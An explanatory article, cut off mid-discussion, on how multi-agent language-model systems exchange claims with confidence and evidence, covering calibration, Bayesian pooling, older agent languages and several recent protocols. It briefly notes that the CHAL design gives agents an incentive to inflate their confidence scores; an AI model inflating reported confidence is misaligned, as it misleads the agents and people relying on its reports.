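# Structured claim exchange between AI agents: propositions, confidence and evidence

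## What a claim triple is and what it is meant to replace

In structured claim exchange, AI agents share what they have found by sending each other short messages in a fixed form instead of free text. An agent is a program built around a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that can also use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers often put several agents on one task, say one to search, one to run tests and one to write the answer, and the group has to reach a single conclusion. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026), a benchmark for such groups, points out that agents later in a workflow see only what earlier ones wrote down. If a fact is left out of the messages, the rest of the group has to find it again or do without it.

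A claim triple is a message with three parts: a proposition, the sender's confidence in it, and a summary of the sender's evidence. The proposition has to be either true or false, and precise enough that sender and receiver mean the same thing by it, which rules out a statement like "The checkout code has problems."

### One finding in two forms

Imagine that a software test has begun to fail, and an agent has searched for the cause among the recent changes to the code (programmers call each recorded change a commit). In free text its report might read:

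> The checkout test began failing on Tuesday. It passed on the commit just before X, so X looks like the cause. X changes date parsing, and the test compares two dates, which fits. I only ran the test once on the older commit, though, and the server was slow that afternoon.

The same finding as a claim triple:

- Proposition: commit X causes the failing test.
- Confidence: 0.8.
- Evidence: the test passes on the commit before X.

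A second agent can compare the proposition with its own claims. If that agent has concluded that commit Y is to blame, even a simple program can flag the conflict. The confidence helps the receiver decide whether to undo X at once or check for ten more minutes. The evidence summary lets it repeat the check and notice when a third agent's report rests on the same test run.

The triple omits the detail about dates, which explains why X would break this test, and the agent's statement that it ran the test only once. The single run may be the most important fact in the paragraph to a receiver that knows this test occasionally fails at random. To include it in the summary, the sender would have had to guess that someone would need it.

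Bai and Shi give a similar comparison from their benchmark. An agent has looked up whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and its finding appears as plain text, as a message with labelled slots, and as a machine-readable record. All three contain the essential facts that both men are American and where each was born. The two structured versions add the agent's status, the next step, and a confidence level, given as the word "high" rather than a number. The plain text is the shortest, so a fixed form does not always save space.

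### Debate and voting

Agents usually confer through free-form debate. Each agent writes an answer with its reasoning, reads the unrestricted text of the others, and revises. After some rounds the group takes the answer its members agree on, holds a vote, or leaves the choice to a separate judge model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies of the method and found 151 distinct designs. Agents exchange natural language in 99.3% of the designs, but the survey's only other category is messages made of numerical vectors, so text in fixed fields would presumably count as natural language too. Stronger evidence that debate is free-form is that 86.1% of the designs pass every message on verbatim, while 10.6% shorten it first. Some of the verbatim designs attach a confidence score to the full text, which makes their messages partly structured. The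 survey's search for papers ended in July 2025, so it misses most of the recent work on structured messages.

In a majority vote, the agents answer separately, without exchanging messages, and the most common answer wins. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Because the agents don't communicate, they can't talk each other out of correct answers, but they also can't share a fact that only one of them has.

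Claim triples sit between free debate and simple voting. Whether they are a good compromise depends on what a group loses or gains when its members compress their reasoning into triples, and on whether its conclusions are right more often than those of a group that debates freely or votes. Knowing the first does not settle the second, because compression may remove a caveat that mattered, but may also remove the fluent prose with which a mistaken agent would have won the argument.

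### What the 0.8 means

The simplest way to read a confidence of 0.8 is as a probability, meaning that the sender gives the proposition an 80% chance of being true. A receiver can then check the number against results. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about eight of every ten claims it makes at 0.8 are true. Calibration alone does not make confidence values useful. An agent that gives 0.5 to every claim, when half of them are true, is perfectly calibrated, but its values do not help a receiver tell true claims from false ones.

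Bayes' rule shows where a figure like 0.8 might come from. Suppose the agent began with an even chance that X was the cause. If X is the cause, the test is certain to pass on the commit before X. If something else is the cause, suppose the test has a one in four chance of passing there. A pass is then four times as likely if X is the cause, so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8. The probability after the agent has taken the evidence into account is called the posterior.

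Two agents' posteriors are easier to combine in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.8 has 1.39 (with natural logarithms). Suppose a second agent, which also began at even odds, removes commit X from the current code and sees the test pass, a result that is again four times as likely if X is to blame as if it is not. Its posterior is also 0.8. Adding the two log-odds gives 2.77, which corresponds to odds of 16:1 and a probability of 0.94. Averaging the two probabilities would give only 0.8.

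But if the second agent had only read the log of the first agent's test run, the right answer would be 0.8, not 0.94. The propositions and confidence values are the same in both cases, so a receiver can tell them apart only by the evidence summaries.

A vote discards how confident each agent is. Suppose two agents put the probability that commit X is the cause at 0.55, and a third, with much better evidence, puts it at 0.05. The vote blames X by two to one. If all three started from even odds and their evidence is independent, the same arithmetic gives log-odds of 0.20 + 0.20 − 2.94 = −2.54, or a probability of about 0.07 that X is the cause.

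Researchers often score stated probabilities with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. A claim stated at 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if it is true and 1.61 if it is false. At 0.99, the losses are 0.01 and 4.61. If 80% of an agent's claims are true and it reports 0.8 on each, its average loss is 0.50. If it reports 0.99 on each, its average loss is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by reporting 0.5 on each.

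"Confidence" has two other meanings, though, and designers of message formats do not always keep them apart.

A probability can be more or less firm. An agent may give 0.8 after one test run or after a hundred, and a receiver should expect the figure to change much more in the first case. *ICD 203*, the 2015 directive on analytic standards, requires US intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Even so, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, questions from senior readers revealed confusion when an assessment put the likelihood and the confidence in one sentence. A message with a single field named "confidence" can cause the same confusion.

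An agent can send both its confidence and the amount of evidence behind it. *SMADE-IE* (2026) describes a debate system for extracting information from text. The system represents confidence in a candidate answer as a Beta distribution, a two-parameter curve over possible probabilities. One parameter totals the supporting evidence and the other the refuting evidence. Totals of 8 and 2 give an average of 0.8, and so do 80 and 20. One more unit of refuting evidence lowers the first average to 0.73 but the second only to 0.79.

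The remaining meaning is the sender's reliability, which is a property of an agent across many claims, whereas the other two belong to a particular claim. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol that stores the two kinds of number in different places. An agent's identity card carries a quality hint between 0 and 1, while each result carries its own confidence score and a note of how the agent arrived at that score. In the paper's examples, a small Qwen model has a quality hint of 0.85, and one of its results has a self-reported confidence of 0.84. A receiver that treated these similar figures as interchangeable would be making a mistake. It should instead use the sender's track record to correct the stated probability. If only six in ten of a sender's claims at 0.8 have been true, the receiver should read the sender's next 0.8 as 0.6.

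### Ancestors

The idea that software agents should send messages of a declared type is over thirty years old. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a format in which every message begins with a performative, a word that marks the content as an assertion, a query or a command. In lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), the performative "tell" means "it is true that", and "ask-if" means "is it true that". In one of the 1994 examples, an agent asks for the price of IBM shares, and the message has separate fields for the question, the receiver, the language of the question and the vocabulary it assumes. KQML software ignores the content itself, except to find where it begins and ends. A claim triple, by contrast, always makes an assertion, and the assertion itself is structured.

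FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, later wrote a similar standard language, FIPA-ACL, and defined each type of message in formal logic. Under FIPA (2002), an agent may "inform" another of a proposition only if it believes the proposition, wants the receiver to believe it, and does not already think the receiver has a view on it. Whether the receiver comes to believe the proposition depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". This trust is the third meaning of confidence, and the receiver has to work it out. The standard has no numerical confidence. Between belief and disbelief it has only an operator for thinking a proposition more likely than not, which would cover both 0.55 and 0.95. An "inform" message also has no field for evidence.

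The evidence field has a different ancestor, in the philosophy of argument. Stephen Toulmin proposed in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that an argument has up to six kinds of element, where formal logic sees only premises and a conclusion. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them with Toulmin's own example of Harry, who may or may not be a British subject. What Toulmin at first called data later became "grounds", as *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) notes. Here is the scheme with the failing test beside it:

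| Toulmin's element | Harry | The failing test | Place in a claim triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Commit X causes the failure | Proposition |
| Grounds | He was born in Bermuda | The test passes on the commit before X | Evidence summary |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | If a test passes just before a change and fails after it, the change is generally the cause | None |
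| Qualifier | Presumably | 0.8 | Confidence, roughly |
| Backing | British statutes | Experience with earlier failures | None |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he became an American | The test fails at random | None |

Toulmin's qualifier only roughly matches confidence, because it marks the strength of the step from grounds to claim, while a posterior also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. The bigger difference is that the triple has no warrant, so the receiver has to supply the rule that leads from the evidence to the proposition, and the exceptions to that rule. Most programmers would supply the same rule for a failing test, but in medicine or law two agents could easily supply different rules and never discover it.

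Some formats therefore keep more of the argument. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) requires each claim to include at least three explicit reasoning steps and a prediction that could prove the claim wrong, on the grounds that a single strength value would hide gaps in the inference. *SMADE-IE* uses a six-part Toulmin-style argument, and its confidence is computed by a separate scoring model rather than by the agent that made the claim.

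"Claim triple" describes many formats that go by different names and follow no single standard. The formats share a core of proposition, confidence and evidence, but they differ in what else they carry and, most importantly, in what their confidence field means. An experiment tests something different depending on whether agents send the word "high", send the number 0.84, or have an outside program calculate the number for them.

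## Protocols that exchange claims, confidence and evidence

A protocol for exchanging claims must specify who fills in the confidence field and how the receiver uses the number. The simplest design would have each sender state its own probability, as agents do in the LLM Delegate Protocol, and leave the receivers to combine the figures. The designs below rely less on the sender's judgment. One does not use the sender's confidence at all, two use a separate model to assign the scores, and the others apply fixed formulas to the agents' numbers.

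### Evidence that has to pass a check

Language models in a discussion often change their answers because the other agents sound confident or outnumber them. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) describes a protocol meant to prevent this. Agents may write to each other in free text, but only the evidence tokens attached to a message can shift a belief towards a new answer. A token is a record with five fields: type, content, provenance, time of issue and signature. It might hold a tool's output, a passage from an approved source, or a checking model's verdict on whether a passage supports a claim.

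Each agent's belief is a probability distribution over a fixed list of hypotheses. In the default version a central program, the router, stores these distributions, and the agents cannot edit them. Before the discussion starts, each agent's contract is public. It lists triggers in order of priority, an update rule for each trigger, and a fallback for rounds in which no trigger fires. In every round the router does the following for each agent:

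1. It collects the tokens in the messages that the agent has received.
2. It discards any token with the wrong format or a bad signature, or one that fails a test for its type. For a tool result, the test may be to run the tool again and compare the outputs.
3. It finds the highest-priority trigger that the messages satisfy, such as "a valid token contradicts the claim".
4. If it can point to valid tokens that satisfy the trigger, it applies the update rule. Otherwise it applies the fallback.
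5. It logs the trigger, the tokens and the new belief.

In Alqithami's example, an agent gives a news claim a probability of 0.6. A peer writes "Everyone agrees it is False" and attaches nothing. No trigger can fire, so the router applies the fallback, which moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 0.5, to 0.59. In the next round, a peer sends a valid citation that contradicts the claim. The contract's rule for this case divides the odds by four, which lowers the probability to 0.59/(0.59 + 4 × 0.41), or about 0.265.

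Whoever wrote the contract chose the factor of four. It would be the same for a weak citation as for a strong one, as long as both meet the threshold for counting as a contradiction, and the peer's own confidence doesn't affect it.

The formal guarantee covers rounds without valid evidence. It assumes that every trigger requires at least one valid token, that the fallback never changes an agent's top-ranked hypothesis or raises that hypothesis's probability, and that the router follows the rules. Under these assumptions, no agent changes its leading hypothesis or becomes more confident in it, even if it is wrong, however long the agents talk without valid tokens. The proof takes only a few lines because the fallback is the only update available in such rounds, and the assumptions already rule out both changes.

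But an agent that starts out wrong stays wrong until evidence arrives, and a false statement can have a genuine signature. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of hypotheses, so it doesn't cover discussions in which someone thinks of a new answer.

Much of the benefit in Alqithami's tests comes from keeping the model's first answer. On 3,000 questions from KAIROS, a benchmark of peer pressure on language models, GPT-4o was right 72.4% of the time when it answered alone and 69.8% of the time after it had interacted with peers and reflected. The messages contained no valid evidence, so the contract restored the first answer every time. Accuracy returned to 72.4%, the same score GPT-4o would have got by ignoring the discussion. The contract blocked 327 changes from right to wrong, but also 249 from wrong to right.

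A second test did include evidence. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to classify 200 claims as supported by the scientific literature, contradicted by it or left open. The pressure came from three messages with arguments against the model's first answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, alone | 49.0% |
| With retrieved passages | 61.5% |
| With retrieved passages and pressure | 33.5% |
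| Same, accepted only if the answer cites some retrieved document | 33.5% |
| Same, accepted only under the contract, otherwise the first answer | 53.0% |
| Contract, but with a socially influenced answer as the fallback | 29.5% |

The fourth row shows that requiring a citation without checking that it supported the answer gave no protection, which matters for any format with an evidence field. The contract checked for support by accepting an answer only if a separate model had labelled a passage as agreeing with it and the answer cited that passage's document. But the last row suggests that most of the protection came from returning to the first answer, since accuracy fell sharply when the fallback changed. Compared with the first answer, the contract made 20 changes for the better and 12 for the worse, a gain small enough to be chance (p = 0.215). On claims held back to test the checking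 model, only about half of its "supports" and "contradicts" labels were right.

Alqithami also ran simulations in which the agents were equations rather than language models. Twenty-five agents shared five tokens, each with a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. The contract reached 91.5% accuracy when it required one token or three, as did an updater that used the same tokens without a gate and ignored the other agents' opinions. When the contract required all five tokens to agree, accuracy fell to 51.1%. When a shared error flipped all five labels together, accuracy was 84.0% with or without this requirement.

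### Arguments scored by a separate model

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) scores each argument as it arrives, whereas a contract fixes the weight of evidence in advance. It does this in simulated debates on questions such as whether to introduce compulsory voting. The messages are ordinary prose, and software on the receiving side turns each one into records with five fields: a claim, its direction (for or against the proposition), its strength from 0 to 1, its source, and a flag marking it as active or archived.

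The process has four steps before the agent replies. A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks the direction of each. A second model scores their strength; in the main version it is a classifier that learned from crowd ratings of argument quality. The system then looks for near-duplicates. It turns each claim into a vector that represents its meaning, and if a new claim points the same way as an old one and the vectors are close enough, only the stronger of the two stays active. Finally, it recomputes the agent's position from the active records:

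L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here pᵢ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and sᵢ is its strength. The weight γᵢ is the agent's anchoring, a, for arguments it started with, and its uptake, u, for arguments from the debate. The sum L is in log-odds, and S converts it to a stance between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour). The agent's language model receives S and the strongest arguments on each side, and writes a reply to match S, which the model cannot change.

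Suppose an agent starts with a single argument in favour, of strength 0.8, and has anchoring 1 and uptake 0.4. Then L = ln 1.8 = 0.59, and the stance is 0.29. Its opponent makes an argument against, of strength 0.7. This subtracts ln(1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = ln 1.28 = 0.25, which leaves L at 0.34 and the stance at 0.17. The opponent then rewords the same argument, and the classifier rates the new version 0.9. The system archives the old version and subtracts ln 1.36 instead of ln 1.28, so the stance falls only to 0.14. Counting both versions would have lowered it to 0.02, which is almost neutral.

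The rule resembles a Bayesian update in that each argument multiplies the odds by a factor, 1 + su, but this factor has little to do with evidence. With uptake at or below 1, as in all the reported experiments, no argument can more than double the odds, while the test run in the earlier example multiplied them by four. The strength score measures how good the crowd would find the argument, rather than how much more likely the argument would be if the proposition were true than if it were false. Yang and colleagues openly say that their extractor accepts anecdotes and rhetorical questions by design, because they want to model how people deliberate.

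The duplicate check compares the meanings of reports, not their sources. If two agents independently run the same test and report the same result, the system may merge their reports and lose an independent confirmation. It may also count a single result twice if the result reaches the agent in two very different descriptions.

Yang and colleagues tested the components separately. On 100 short arguments, the extractor found at least one claim in 97 and got the direction of the strongest claim right in 94 of those 97. It also split 20 of the 100 into several claims, which can cause one argument to be counted several times. The classifier's strength scores correlated with crowd ratings at 0.72, on data similar to its training data. When a language model assigned the strengths instead, the correlation was 0.09. A protocol that asks a language model to grade arguments from 0 to 1 may therefore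 get scores with almost no information about quality as people judge it.

The main comparison used 150 debates between two agents with opposite starting positions. After 15 rounds, an outside model scored each side's text on the scale from −1 to +1. The average gap between the two sides was 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 when a prompt told agents to reconsider after every message, and 1.02 when agents with that prompt could also retrieve stored arguments. With only five topics, a conservative test gives p = 0.0625 for each difference. None of the topics has a known right answer, so the debates can show whether agents converge but not whether they converge on a correct answer.

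Researchers replayed human discussions to compare the update rule with real changes of opinion. Of 2,495 participants, 1,379 ended where they had started and 400 moved against the balance of the arguments they had received. Across all participants, the rule's typical error in predicting the final stance was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for predicting no change. The rule's advantage was much larger for the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments (0.395 against 0.718), but the researchers could identify that group only after seeing their final stances.

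### Beliefs with an internal structure

CHAL, the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language, records which arguments depend on which, whereas the Belief Engine stores arguments as a flat list. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* describes CHAL, which calls for reasoning steps and a risky prediction with every claim. An agent's belief contains a thesis, definitions, assumptions, items of evidence, claims, counterpositions and open uncertainties. Every item has an identifier, such as E1 or C2, so that an opponent can attack that exact item. All items except counterpositions and open uncertainties also have a strength between 0 and 1.

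Written this way, the claim about the failing test would keep the caveat that the triple dropped:

- E1: the test passes on the commit before X (0.95).
- A1: the test does not fail at random (0.6).
- C1: commit X causes the failure (depends on E1 and A1).
- Prediction: if someone removes X from the current code, the test will pass.

No item may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If the agent had given C1 a strength of 0.9, CHAL would lower it to 0.6, the strength of A1. When another agent shows that the test is unreliable and A1 drops to 0.3, C1 also drops to 0.3.

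The agents first state their beliefs and then question each other's. A separate adjudicator model scores the exchange for logic and ethics, with weights that the user chooses. Each agent then revises its own belief through patches, small edits that add an item or change an existing one. A program applies the patches, enforces the limits and recomputes the strength of the thesis, which the agent can't set directly. With the default settings the formula is

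thesis strength = (average strength of the claims) × n/(n + 1)

where n is the number of claims. Three claims that average 0.8 give 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60. A fourth claim at 0.8 raises the result to 0.64, and a fourth at 0.5 lowers it to 0.58. The program works out such gains in advance and tells the agent which kind of revision would help its thesis most.

The result is not a probability. A thesis that rests on one claim can never exceed 0.5, even if the claim is certain. Adding claims raises the result even when they all come from the same piece of evidence, and two agents with contradictory theses can both reach 0.64. The weakest-link limit isn't a rule of probability either. If a conclusion needs two independent premises, each with a probability of 0.6, that argument gives it a probability of only 0.36, but the limit would allow 0.6. When two unreliable witnesses independently report the same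 thing, the claim can deserve more confidence than either witness, but the limit prevents this.

Agents also have an obvious reason to inflate their numbers, since CHAL instructs them to make the thesis as strong as possible. The designers rely on opponents to attack inflated values. It is hard to tell whether this works, because the experiments used questions without settled answers and so couldn't measure whether the agents ended up right. The designers do report that the adjudicator's value system influences the direction of the debate and that a more diverse council refines every agent's beliefs.

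*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that forecasts yes-or-no questions by searching the web. The agent keeps a record with nearly the same fields as a claim triple: a probability, a separate confidence level that can show how firm the probability is, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. After each search, the agent rewrites the record and chooses its next action, for up to ten steps. The record serves as the agent's own memory, and no other agent reads it. Murphy runs the agent five times on each question without passing findings between runs, then averages the five final probabilities.

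The experiments are still informative because they test whether such a record helps the model that writes it. Murphy used 400 past questions and scored the forecasts on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average squared error). Perfect forecasts score 100, and a constant 50% scores 50. Adding the record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 70.2 by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's score of 70.3 by 2.0 points. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which is compatible with no effect. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ.

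A smaller experiment tests compression more directly. One version of the agent kept its whole history, while the other kept only the instructions, the latest record, and the latest action with its result. On the 92 questions both completed, the short memory scored 75.1 and the full history 72.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4, so discarding the history did little or no harm and may have helped. However, the same model wrote and read the record while working on the same question, so the result may not hold for a receiver with different evidence.

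Murphy also gave another model the reasoning from all five runs, without their probabilities, and let that model decide. This did worse than averaging the probabilities, though Murphy gives no figures for it.

### Graphs that a program can merge

Averaging final probabilities discards the reasons behind them. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) describes a method in which a program combines the agents' reasons before computing a probability-like score. Each agent works alone and produces a tree with the claim at the root. Below the claim are arguments that support or attack it, and further arguments may support or attack those. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1.

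The merging program starts at the claim and works down layer by layer. It merges two arguments if both support, or both attack, the same parent and their texts are similar enough. The merged argument takes the average or the maximum of their scores. A standard formula then computes the claim's strength. It combines the supporters into one number, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and does the same for the attackers. The claim then moves from its base score by the difference between the two numbers, towards 1 if the supporters are stronger and towards 0 if the attackers are.

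Take the failing test again, with scores from a worked example by Gorur and colleagues (without its lowest layer). The claim that commit X is to blame has a base score of 0.5. The agents offer these arguments:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The test passes on the commit before X (0.8) | X changes date parsing, which the test uses (0.4) |
| Attack | The test sometimes fails at random (0.2) | The test is known to be unreliable (0.7) |

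The two attacks are equivalent, so the program merges them and averages their scores to 0.45. The supporting arguments differ and stay separate, with a combined strength of 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. Support exceeds attack by 0.43, so the claim moves 43% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.715. If the program used the maximum instead of the average, the attack would count as 0.7 and the claim would end at 0.59. If it had not detected that the attacks were equivalent, their combined strength would have been 0.76 and the claim would have ended at 0.56. How the program merges arguments can therefore change the result as much as a piece of evidence would.

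Gorur and colleagues require that merging identical scores leaves the score unchanged. If two agents both give an argument 0.8, its merged score is also 0.8. That score is too cautious if each agent made its own observation, and the graph has no provenance field to show whether they did.

Gorur and colleagues tested the method on two forecasting datasets with groups of two or three agents and six base models. Some agents argued from the model's own knowledge and others from retrieved documents. They report that merging the agents' arguments can improve accuracy, especially with three agents. The agents never reply to each other, so the experiments don't test whether a structured discussion helps.

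*SMADE-IE* adds replies to the exchange. Its agents label the names in a text, and a dispute begins when two of them label the same name differently, such as "Amazon" as a person and as an organisation. Each agent writes a Toulmin-style argument, including a rebuttal that could count against its own claim. An external scoring model then rates each argument from 0 to 1 by how well the text supports it. Only the two highest-rated candidates continue. This reduces the number of messages, but a correct label can be dropped before the debate if it is badly argued.

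The rating sets the starting point of the Beta distribution that represents the candidate's confidence. With a rating of 0.8 and a starting weight of 5, the candidate begins with 4 units of support and 1 of refutation. The weight is smaller if the sentence supports the agent's own rebuttal, so an argument with a plausible exception is easier to overturn.

Next, each side attacks the other's grounds and warrant. The external model rates the attack and the part under attack, and the difference between the ratings sets an attack score between 0 and 1. If the text supports both equally, the score is 0.5. In the first round, an attack with that score adds 0.5 to each total, raising them to 4.5 and 1.5 and lowering the candidate's confidence from 0.80 to 0.75. A stronger attack adds more to the refuting side. Parts that keep losing drop out of the argument permanently, and the debate stops once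 the confidences settle or one candidate is clearly ahead.

On nine benchmarks, the system beat the best existing methods by an average of 3.8 to 14.5 points, depending on the task, on F1, a 0-to-100 score that reflects both missed items and false ones. It used 80% to 85% less text than an earlier multi-agent system on the two datasets for which the paper's summary gives figures. But the system also sends easy sentences down a shorter path and calls only the agents that seem relevant. Either change could account for much of the saving, so the totals do not show how much the structured arguments contributed.

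### What a deployed standard carries

These are all research designs, whereas A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard for connecting agents from different developers. Google published it in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. In version 0.3 of the specification, from July 2025, a message has a role, identifiers that tie it to a task and a conversation, and a list of parts, each of which holds text, a file or structured data. It has no field for confidence or evidence. The specification does provide an optional free-form metadata field and a way to declare extensions, so two developers could already use A2A to send claims with their confidence and evidence. They would first have to agree on field names and on what a confidence of 0.8 means, because the standard defines neither.

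### The designs compared

| Design | Who sets the confidence | Is the evidence checked? | Who combines the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts of Alqithami | The router, by rules fixed in advance | Yes: format, signature and type-specific tests; a model may judge what the evidence supports | The router, separately for each agent |
| Belief Engine of Yang and colleagues | A formula, from a classifier's strength scores | No: the classifier rates quality, not truth | The receiving agent's update program |
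| CHAL | The agent for single items, within limits; a formula for the thesis | Only through opponents' questions and an adjudicator | Nobody merges them; each agent revises its own belief |
| Forecasting memory of Murphy | The agent itself | A filter removes search results that leak the outcome; nothing checks whether they are true | No exchange; a program averages the final probabilities of separate runs |
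| Merged graphs of Gorur and colleagues | Base scores in each agent's graph, then a formula | No separate check when the graphs merge | A merging program |
| *SMADE-IE* | An external scoring model | Yes, against the sentence under discussion | A program that updates and compares the two leading candidates |
| A2A, version 0.3 | No such field | No such field | Left to the developer |

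## What theory says is lost when evidence becomes a probability

A receiver that gets a confidence of 0.8 cannot see the evidence behind it. Probability theory shows exactly when this matters if every sender is an ideal Bayesian, one that honestly reports the correct posterior given everything it has observed. Language models fall short of that ideal, but the losses described here come from the message format and would remain even if every agent reasoned perfectly.

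### When the probabilities are enough

Three agents monitoring a machine have all read the same inspection report, which on its own puts the probability of a fault at 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each agent also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors signal a fault. A fault signal is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one, so each agent arrives at odds of 3.5 to 1 and reports a probability of 0.778.

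The average of the three reports is also 0.778, as if two of the sensors did not exist. Adding the three log-odds gives 3.76, or a probability of 0.977, which is too high. Each agent's figure already includes the inspection report, so the sum counts the report three times. The remedy is to subtract the surplus copies:

log-odds(joint) = Σ log-odds(pᵢ) − (n − 1) × log-odds(p₀)

Here pᵢ is agent i's probability, n is the number of agents, and p₀ is the forecast from the shared information alone. In the example, 3.76 − 2 × 0.41 = 2.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.950. An agent that had seen the report and all three sensors would have reached the same probability.

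A multiplicative rule of this kind goes back to Bordley's *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (1982). Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) calls the rule corrected Bayesian pooling and uses the monitoring task as its example of where probability reports lose nothing. The rule works because each agent's odds are the shared odds multiplied by the strength of its private evidence. Dividing the agent's odds by the shared odds recovers that strength, so the group never needs to know what the evidence was. Dietrich's *Bayesian Group Belief* (2008) presents this as the attraction of the rule, since private evidence may be too complex to put into words. For example, a juror may have noticed a suspicious smile that the others wouldn't have recognised as one.

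The receiver does need p₀, however. Dietrich calculates what a group of two should believe when both members report the same probability but the shared forecast varies. For two reports of 0.75, the results are:

| Shared forecast | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.988 |
| 0.25 | 0.964 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the last row, both agents started at 0.9 and found evidence against the proposition, so their combined evidence should lower the probability further than either agent's did alone. A claim triple has no field for the starting probability, so a receiver that gets 0.75 can't tell whether the sender found evidence for or against the proposition unless it already knows where the sender started.

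If the agents began from different priors, Dietrich multiplies together each agent's ratio of posterior to prior and applies the result to a prior for the group, which somebody has to choose. The derivation also requires the group to accept each agent's reading of its own evidence. If the juror overrates the smile, the others can't correct the mistake because they haven't heard about the smile.

The rule also assumes that the private observations are independent given the truth. Once we know whether the machine is faulty, knowing one sensor's reading must not help us predict the others. Without that knowledge, the readings are correlated, because a fault makes every sensor more likely to signal. Loose wiring that affects two sensors would violate the assumption, and experiments with reports correlated in this way come later.

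Independence can also fail because the proposition lumps several possibilities together. Suppose exactly one of the commits X, Y and Z broke a test, and each is equally likely to have done so. One agent clears Y and another clears Z. Each gives X a probability of 1/2, although their combined findings show that X is to blame. Corrected pooling, with a starting probability of 1/3, gives only 2/3. If both agents had cleared Y, they would also have each reported 1/2, but the right answer would have been 1/2.

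The two tests are independent given the guilty commit, but not given "it was not X", because then clearing Y incriminates Z. The agents can avoid this problem by sending a probability for every commit. For X, Y and Z, the first agent would send 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the second would send 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Only X has a positive probability in both lists. Alqithami's router stores such distributions, whereas a claim triple about X alone contains only the probability of X.

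### When the probabilities carry nothing

In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. There are two types, both equally likely, and the order and the delivery are independent. The proposition is that the delivery matches the order. Whichever type an agent sees, the chance of a match is still even, so both agents correctly report 50%. Together they know whether the delivery matches, but someone who reads only their reports learns nothing about it.

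Chu and Shen measure this with the reporting loss, the rise in the best achievable log loss when agents send exact probabilities in place of their evidence. Let Y be the answer, S the shared information, U all the private evidence, and P the agents' exact probabilities. Then

reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

H is conditional entropy, the lowest average log loss achievable with the information after the bar. I is conditional mutual information, which here measures how much someone who already had the reports would still learn about the answer from the evidence.

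For the connectors, the best forecast from the reports is 0.5, which has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The best forecast from the two types is always correct, at 0 or 1, so its loss is zero. The reporting loss is therefore log 2, the largest possible for a yes-or-no question, while for the machine with three sensors it is zero.

An evidence summary prevents this loss if it includes the observation itself, such as "the order specifies type A". The receiver can then compare the two types and ignore both confidence values. A summary such as "checked the order form" doesn't help, because it gives only the source. The agents could also change the proposition, since "the customer ordered type A", at a confidence of 1, conveys everything the first agent knows. The loss therefore depends on which proposition the agents report and whether they attach evidence.

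Even when the reporting loss is zero, a standard formula may not find the right answer. Suppose that 80% of orders and 80% of deliveries are type A. An agent that sees type A then reports 0.8, and one that sees type B reports 0.2. The receiver can tell the types from these reports, so the reporting loss is zero. If both agents see type B, the connectors match, but both agents report 0.2, and corrected pooling turns this into 0.03. To get the right answer, the receiver must know how common the types are and infer "type B" from 0.2, which means using the probability as a code for the evidence.

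### Agreement and accuracy

The agents might recover the missing evidence if they kept exchanging probabilities, each revising its own in response to the other's. Economists and computer scientists have studied such exchanges for fifty years, starting with a theorem about how they must end.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The proof uses the set of situations consistent with what is common knowledge. The first person's private information divides this set into parts, and their posterior must be the same in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is a weighted average of the posteriors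 in the parts, so it equals that same posterior. This also holds for the second person, with the same prior and the same set, so the two posteriors are equal.

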